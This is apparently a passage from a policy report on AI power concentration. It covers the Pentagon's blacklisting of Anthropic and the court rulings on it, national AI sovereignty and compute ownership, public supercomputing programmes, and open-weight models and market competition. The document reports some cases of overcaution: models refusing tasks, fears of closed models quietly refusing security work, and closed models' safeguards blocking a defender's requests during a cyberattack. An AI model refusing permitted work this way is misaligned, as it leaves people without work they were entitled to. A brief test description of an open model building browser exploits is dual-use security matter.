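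| | San Francisco, August 2026 | Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, 2–1 |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |
| Main reason | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public views | Anthropic can influence how its models behave, whatever its motives |

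Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order by Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

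myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the law before it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges worried that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. But they rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against it, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding about the same dispute.

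Some of the court's reasoning would apply to almost any AI supplier. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks that the model had refused, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. OpenAI and Google also train and update their own models, so this part of the test gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion over which supplier to treat as a risk. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing, summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

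On 18 November, the government asked the full court to reject that petition (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The September ruling stands unless the court rehears the case.

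Both sides had alternatives, which helps explain why neither gave way. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI for classified work at about the time it broke with Anthropic. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it had enough other customers to keep its restrictions and still go public in November. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military would have had the same legal right to refuse but been much less able to use it. Anthropic therefore had real but expensive autonomy from the Pentagon, and almost none in practice from the Commerce Department, which could stop its sales to everyone.

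### What a country can be sovereign over

Foreign customers also lost access to Fable 5 in June, although their own governments had no part in the decision. Many governments were already trying to reduce this kind of risk by pursuing AI sovereignty. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines this as the ability to govern strategically important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, with enough practical control over data, computing, models and safety. AI sovereignty ranges from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers.

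The word covers several kinds of control, each of which leaves a different gap.

| What the country has | What it gains | What outsiders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal jurisdiction over AI services | It can regulate and fine companies that serve its residents | Withdraw the service |
| Data centres on its territory | It can inspect them and give orders to the people who run them | Give orders to a foreign operator through its home government |
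| Domestic ownership of the provider | No foreign government is the operator's home government | Stop selling it chips, spare parts and software |
| Domestically made chips | Supply continues during a chip embargo | Stop selling it the machines and materials for making chips |

Two governments can claim authority over the same data center. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that international law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. Files that a German ministry keeps in Frankfurt with an American cloud provider are therefore subject to both German and American law.

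Almost no country can achieve sovereignty over chips because there are so few upstream suppliers. Most national programmes focus on location and ownership.

### Where AI computing is and who owns it

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, compared where AI compute is located with who owns it. They examined nine large cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70 per cent of the global market. They used the companies' customer websites to list every cloud region (a cluster of large, connected data centres) and record which regions offered AI accelerators.

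Researchers found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training models and nine had only chips suited to running them. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Brazil was the only country in South America with any AI regions, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

Counting by owner changes the results a good deal. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the ownership figures.

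| | AI regions on its territory | AI regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| Europe | 27 (EU only) | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | 0 |

The EU has 27 AI regions, slightly more than the United States, but European companies run at most six of them. American companies run at least 61 regions outside the United States. If AI sovereignty requires a country to have domestically owned regions on its own territory, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it.

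The study counts a region with a few hundred old processors the same as one with 100,000 new ones, so the table probably understates the American lead. The study also leaves out data centres that companies build for their own use and, as the researchers acknowledge, smaller local providers. A country with a zero in the last row may therefore still have a cloud industry, but none of the nine companies is based there.

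Richardson and colleagues tried to allow for size. They collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States, and used reported investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the $360 billion total. They operated 56 per cent, by value, of the projects described as being for AI. Companies from the host country operated 11 per cent of the total.

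The operator is unknown for 36 per cent of the value. Among projects with a known operator, the American share would be 75 per cent, but that figure is probably too high because the search started from a list of well-known companies, many of them American, so small local operators were more likely to be recorded as unknown. The data also stop in 2024. Even so, two studies using different methods both found that data centres built at home are often run by a foreign company.

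### India's programme, layer by layer

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The government pays part of the cost when start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent AI chips from private data-centre companies, most of them Indian. By late 2025 these companies offered about 38,000 chips through the scheme. The mission also provides computing power for Indian developers such as Sarvam AI to train their own language models.

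| Layer | Dependence the mission reduces | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Law and location | Indian users can keep sensitive work under Indian jurisdiction | Users of foreign services still rely on decisions made abroad |
| Ownership | An American order to American cloud companies doesn't reach Indian operators directly | Each operator still relies on foreign equipment and support |
| Chips | A larger stock of chips already in the country | Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them, and Washington controls their export |
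| Software | Little | Programs written for Nvidia's tools are expensive to move to other chips |
| Models | Indian models can handle Indian languages and some government work | The most capable models are foreign |

India's autonomy is weakest at the chip layer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped how many advanced chips most countries, including India, could import. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. India avoided the cap because of a decision in Washington that the mission did not influence.

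But the mission does change how quickly a cut-off would hurt. Someone who uses a foreign model over the internet can lose it within hours, as Fable's users did. If chip exports stopped, the 38,000 chips already in India would keep working for years, but India would gradually fall behind. If the world's computing power tripled every year, as a simple Epoch AI projection assumes, a country whose stock stayed the same would have a ninth of its original share after two years.

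The mission is also modest in scale, with a total stock equal to only about 2 per cent of the H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone was using in December 2025. That is enough to train useful models and run public services, but not to compete at the frontier. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it. India's subsidies at least serve both aims, because they make computing cheaper for users and make more of it domestic.

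The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as the work becomes more sensitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. These requirements should protect the most sensitive systems from foreign orders, but they add no computing power. If European providers can't supply enough, officials will have to choose between waiting and granting exceptions.

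### Display or bargaining power

New America's *Re-Coding Agency* (2025) argues that so-called AI sovereignty is often "little more than political theater". By its measure, only the United States and China come close to autonomy, and other countries' national projects may mostly transfer public money to technology companies.

Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed the AI sovereignty products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments. These products can increase domestic control over computing and data, but they often shift a country's dependence without removing it. For example, a country that buys a national computing system from Nvidia may find it expensive to switch to AMD or Intel, according to CIO Dive's summary of the research.

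Some argue that sovereignty can be useful without being complete. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries rely mainly on rules and standards, backed by a small amount of shared computing power. This would make their threats to suppliers believable, because they could carry on for a while if a supplier left. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies at each layer of the AI stack, finds several suppliers where it can and insists on portability.

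Emerson's theory supports the reply. Suppose a foreign AI service is worth 100 a year to a country that has no substitute. The supplier can demand up to 100, in money or political concessions, before the country would do better without the service. If the country has a domestic system worth 40, the most the supplier can demand falls to 60, even if nobody uses the domestic system. The country benefits only if the supplier would otherwise have asked for more than 60, and it has to pay to keep the system ready. An empty data centre that no ministry has tested its software on may be worth much less than 40.

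Large American cloud companies have sold "sovereign" services since 2020, at first mainly offering to store data locally. After Trump returned to office, European governments began to worry that American companies might cut them off, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google responded with significantly different products, according to Lawfare. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many countries now insist on full operational control and sometimes majority local ownership. Suppliers wouldn't make these concessions to customers who couldn't leave, though some of the new terms may be marketing.

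The United Arab Emirates excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia's and Microsoft's products, according to The Decoder. The option to buy from China was valuable partly because the Emirates could trade it away. Doing so gave the country better chips but weakened its position in its next negotiation with Washington.

One way to judge a sovereignty programme is to ask what would still work one week and three years after a foreign supplier or government cut the country off. Local storage with a foreign operator might fail in the first week. Systems that run on India's mission would still work after a week, but the mission would do badly after three years. Neither would have kept Fable 5 available, because Anthropic had to obey an American order wherever the user or the data centre was.

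### When the state is a check and when it takes over

A government that can stop a dangerous release limits the power of the company behind it, but whether this reduces the concentration of power depends on whether anyone can overrule the government. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, deadlines and accountability, from a "reservation of discretion", which depends on relationships and politics. The need to keep hacking tests secret doesn't justify secrecy about everything else. Export rules have long included published technical thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while the government's own assessment methods remain classified.

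Discretion also lets officials ask for things unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which might concern safety at first and later what models may say. Conner gives a hypothetical in which officials secretly name one political party a trusted partner, with early access to new models, and refuse the other party that status. A president could also hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's. In both cases power over AI would move from several competing companies to one office.

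In the Pentagon dispute, the courts provided a working but partial check on state power. Refusing to buy Claude is an ordinary customer's choice, which Anthropic's other customers could ignore. Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic went much further, because it used the military's importance to those contractors to cut the company off from private customers. Judge Lin blocked the order, but Anthropic waited about five months for its first final ruling on the designations themselves.

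The Atlantic Council proposes rules for emergency orders against AI models in public use. Officials would need to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to committees in Congress within 48 hours. An order would expire after thirty days unless officials produced new evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models but has no power to restrict them, would assess safety, and the Commerce Department could enforce restrictions only after the centre issued a written finding. The time limit wouldn't have helped in June, because the shutdown lasted only nineteen days, but the separate safety finding might have, since the Commerce Department couldn't have acted on its own judgement.

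One drawback of these reforms is that developers would have a reason to share fewer test results if those results could lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. That would work for things the government can measure from outside, such as what a released model can do, but not for problems that only the developer knows about.

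American reforms would also do little for people elsewhere. American companies can sue their government and American voters can replace it, but a hospital in Delhi that relies on an American model can do neither. Before June 2026 the hospital depended on the developer's decisions, and now it also has to consider the Commerce Department's. The Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarises a Politeia Research Foundation article that raises the same worry about America's military allies, whose shared defence increasingly relies on technology that one member can withhold from the others.

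## Public computing and open-weight models

Governments can also give a dominant company's customers alternatives without restricting the company itself. In Emerson's example, a second lender weakens the first lender's power over a home builder, even if the builder never borrows from the second. Publicly funded computing offers researchers and small companies another source of chips, and open-weight models offer almost everyone another source of AI. Neither requires a regulator to catch violations, but they reduce dependence only if people could do their work with the alternative.

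### America's shared research computers

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers, teachers and students access to computing power, data, models and training. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and private partners. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF has now awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR permanently. The award pays for a portal, coordination and user support, so the computing has to come from elsewhere.

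Some public computing comes from the companies that researchers might want to be independent of. Nvidia pledged $30 million, most of it as time on its own cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure credits. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to Claude. Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, promised a million hours on H100 chips, according to NSF. That equals about 114 chips running for a year.

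In 2024 CSET estimated that the pilot's machines had the computing power of roughly 5,000 H100s. One ageing supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5 per cent of it and was due to retire that October. The machines also had other users. The time that NAIRR had allotted to AI projects came to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which the machines could have done in ten days at full speed. (CSET left out some hours that NAIRR hadn't yet assigned to a machine.)

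Horizon, a new supercomputer at the University of Texas, is a big improvement. According to the Texas Advanced Computing Center's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), Horizon's 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips were running by July 2026. A Blackwell has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so Horizon's peak speed is roughly that of 10,000 H100s. NAIRR's users will share it with astronomers, earthquake modellers and particle physicists.

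Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 H100s into a single data centre in Memphis in 2024, ten times what Horizon has now. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 17 times the Memphis total. NSF puts its investment in Horizon's facility at over $400 million. At the rate forecasters expect for 2026, the five largest US technology companies would spend that much in a little over five hours.

Horizon therefore can't give a frontier developer an alternative to Amazon or Google, but it can do so for a university group studying how models fail, because that work often needs hundreds of chips, not hundreds of thousands. The group also needs a model to study. If it uses donated access to Claude or ChatGPT, it still relies on the company whose product it is examining. An open-weight model running on a public machine would remove that dependence.

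### Europe's AI factories

Europe's programme is larger and serves businesses directly. The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 AI factories, which combine a supercomputer with technical help, and 13 smaller "antennas". Start-ups and other small companies can use them free of charge. Beginners can get access within two working days, first come, first served, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*. Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026) reports that not every part of the network is operating yet and that a working system may have no places available.

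Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, ranked fifth in the world in June 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* shows that the part that does heavy AI work uses Nvidia technology. Its general-purpose part uses a processor from SiPearl, a French company. LUMI, in Finland, uses AMD's accelerators, so Europe's public buyers have supported a second chip designer, but AMD, like Nvidia, is American and relies on TSMC.

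The EU now wants much larger centres called gigafactories. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, says the original plan was for at least 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, four times the size of an AI factory. An AI factory would then have about 25,000, and a gigafactory would match the Memphis data centre of 2024.

In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. Bug.hr's *Europska unija pokrenula natječaj za AI gigatvornice* reports that up to €10 billion of public money should attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Private consortia will build and run the sites, and governments will buy computing time on them. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners from early 2027, and they will have up to 18 months after signing a contract to start operating. Most sites will therefore probably open in 2028, four years after the Memphis site.

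Bertelsmann Stiftung doubts that more computing will solve Europe's problem, because a shortage of computing may not be the main reason Europe has fallen behind. A start-up may lack customers, capital or experienced engineers instead. Free computing time for development also doesn't provide a permanent place to run the finished product. A company that trains a model on a public machine and then sells it to millions of people will probably still need a commercial cloud.

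### What a user can do without the developer's permission

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, keep their data there and adapt the model to a specialised task. The developer can't raise the price of that copy or withdraw it. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* contrasts this with what happened when Anthropic retired two Claude models, and every application built on them had to switch or stop working. However, users usually can't see an open-weight model's training data or methods, so they can't check the data or reproduce the model.

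Licences can also restrict use. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Alibaba offers a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but limits commercial use of the largest version. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, so it is unclear how far developers could enforce these terms.

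Hardware is the bigger obstacle. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a recommended set-up of 64 or more accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports these figures and quotes Mozilla calling such a model "open but not runnable by most who hold it". The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on a common index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

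Most users of the strongest open models therefore rent hardware or pay a cloud company to run the model for them. They still depend on someone else's data centre, but they can change hosts and keep the same model. A customer of a closed model can use only the hosts its developer has approved.

Open models are also harder for a government to switch off. One order to Anthropic took Fable 5 away from everyone, but no order to Moonshot could delete copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini say their security company tests open models partly for this reason and partly because they fear closed models will quietly refuse security work. A government can still forbid companies from using or hosting an open model. The White House hinted at a ban on Chinese models in late July 2026, and 235 companies had soon signed a letter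 opposing restrictions on open models.

### How far behind open models are

The best open model is about three months behind the best closed ones, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka takes an open model's score on a broad index and finds the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached that score.

| On 3 December 2026 | Score | Days behind |
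|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China), the leading open model | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model | 323 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The gap at launch has not narrowed steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for China's DeepSeek-R1, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026.

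Other measures show a larger gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that Chinese models are up to nine months behind, and on a different index from the same testing company, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 points to Fable 5.2's 65. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on which abilities the tests include. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so a frontier developer's own staff may be further ahead than the public scores indicate.

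RedMonk finds that almost all of the largest and best open models come from China, with a few American exceptions such as Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron. Developers also build on very few of them. The software newsletter Technically cites research showing that 70 per cent of new models derived from existing ones used Alibaba's Qwen, while the share using Meta's Llama fell from about 40 to 10 per cent. Qwen's share alone would contribute 4,900 points to the HHI, far above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

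That figure exaggerates Alibaba's power, because Alibaba can't take back what people have downloaded. But it can choose not to publish the next version, as Meta did. Meta never released the weights of its largest Llama model, Behemoth, and followed Llama with a closed model, Muse Spark. Developers who had built on Llama could keep the old model, but it quickly fell behind.

### Does openness leave upstream power intact?

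David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known argument that openness changes little, in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024). They accepted that open models offer some transparency and let people reuse and extend them. But building and running AI at scale also takes computing power, data, skilled labour and software tools, which a few companies dominate. They concluded that openness alone would not spread power, and that large companies could use the rhetoric of openness to fend off regulation.

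Prices are the strongest evidence against them. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) three years ago and now costs about $0.40. Mozilla credits much of the fall to open models. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and better chips and more efficient software would have lowered prices anyway.

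List prices from November 2026 suggest that competition works well among models just below the most capable ones. According to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost the same, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs four times as much. Developers can apparently charge a lot for a model that has no open equivalent yet, but have to match the going price for one that does. Competition between OpenAI and Google could produce the same pattern, so open models may not be the only cause.

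Usage has changed even faster. RedMonk cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of businesses' tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. Many customers can clearly switch models, though OpenRouter attracts those who find switching easiest. Developers of closed models took 96 per cent of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, but that was before most of this shift in usage, and nobody seems to have published a newer figure.

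Large companies are more cautious, but many use open models alongside closed ones. Mozilla found that 73 per cent of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57 per cent used open ones, so at least 30 per cent must use both. A company that already runs an open model for some of its work can credibly threaten to move more work to it.

The 2024 argument holds up much better for chips and data centres. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that lock-in is weak among models but very clear in computing. AI chips used 9 per cent of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced processes in 2025 and are forecast to use 90 per cent in 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies already have multi-year contracts for that capacity, which newcomers can't quickly obtain.

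Limits on access to chips have affected open-model developers too. Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases after the United States tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. It had trained its earlier GLM-5 model entirely on chips from China's Huawei, so Chinese developers have a partial alternative to Nvidia's chips, but they evidently still want Nvidia's.

Open models may also depend on closed ones. Many people in the industry believe Chinese developers made much of their progress through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Several of those developers deny this. American companies have been making distillation harder. If it mattered as much as its critics claim, open models will fall further behind, and customers will lose an alternative to closed models.

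### Four futures for the market

Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that whether cheap models would spread power depends on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application makers and whoever reaches customers |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with some room for application makers |
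| Specialized Frontiers | Mostly, except in specialised fields | Low | Companies with industry data that rivals lack |
| Big AI | No | High | The largest technology companies and frontier developers |

Power over models is most dispersed in Generic AI, where models resemble medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI they resemble oil, which is interchangeable to buyers but which only very large companies can afford to extract. Big AI is the only one of the four scenarios that would justify the current valuations of frontier developers. Gahntz expects providers of chips and computing to win in every scenario.

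An open-weight model can free a business from dependence on a single developer while leaving it dependent on the companies that sell computing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task is worth $100 to a business, the computing for it costs $30, and the only capable developer charges $90. If someone releases an equally good open model and several competing clouds offer to run it for $35, the developer has to cut its price to about $35 or lose the customer. But if a chip shortage then doubles the cost of computing to $60, the clouds charge $65, and the business can't pay less by changing models.

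The market now looks like a mixture of two patterns. Models that match the frontier of a few months ago are nearly interchangeable and expensive to build, as in Brent Crude AI, while the newest models still sell at a premium, as in Big AI. The second pattern could last a long time, even with excellent free models available, if closed developers keep a lead that customers will pay for.

Gahntz is right that computing providers will sell a great deal in any of these futures, but large sales don't necessarily give them power. If Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei all sold comparable chips to anyone who wanted them, and factories other than TSMC's could make them, chip companies could earn huge revenues without being able to dictate terms. His scenarios would be more useful with a third variable for whether customers can change chips. Some of his recommendations would help them do so, including interoperability,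 lower costs of switching clouds and structural conditions on public spending.

### Public money for the same chip maker

Public computing can increase dependence on Nvidia even as it reduces dependence on cloud companies. Horizon and JUPITER both rely on Nvidia's chips. Students who learn to program on these machines mostly learn Nvidia's tools, which gives their future employers a reason to buy its chips. Before the gigafactory bidding closed, the European Commission had signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips.

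The alternative may be worse for the researchers, who would have to wait for a less convenient machine. But governments can attach conditions. They could pay for software that runs on more than one company's chips, and some evidence suggests this is feasible. A physics group that will use Horizon spent three years adapting its code to accelerators, and the same code has run on 6,000 Intel chips in Aurora, a US government supercomputer. The EU's bidding rules also let consortia set aside part of their purchases for young European suppliers, but don't require it.

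### Weights that nobody can recall

Open release gives dangerous abilities to people whom a closed developer could refuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A closed developer that noticed this could block the account or change the model, but no developer can do that to a copy on someone else's computer.

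Defenders use open models too. RedMonk recounts that when Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help during a cyberattack, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a GLM model instead. Some critics of the safety argument add that building a biological or nuclear weapon has practical obstacles that writing malicious software doesn't, so the risk varies a lot by field.

If defenders can use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses three months before attackers have an open one of the same quality, the delay protects people. It also lets closed developers charge more and keep their customers dependent. A government that wants open models to catch up faster therefore has to help defenders work faster, for example by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

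### Why companies give models away

A company may publish a free model because the model makes something else it sells more valuable. RedMonk explains that Nvidia uses Nemotron to encourage people to buy its hardware, Alibaba and Google use models to attract customers to their clouds, and IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models. China's government supports several open-model developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, as part of its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030.

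Amazon fits this pattern. In 2025 Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, said that open-weight models are expensive to develop and often have no clear way to pay for themselves. A year later Amazon published Ergo. Amazon can earn money whenever a customer runs Ergo or Kimi on its machines, without sharing the payment with a developer. A market full of free models could suit a cloud company better than one in which a few developers, such as Anthropic, can bargain with it.

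These motives don't make the models less useful to the people who download them. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers gains the same freedom from Ergo, whatever Amazon hoped to achieve. Relying on future releases is risky, though, because a company can stop publishing when its strategy changes. RedMonk finds that companies now take longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and that their reasons for the delay have shifted from safety reviews towards business.
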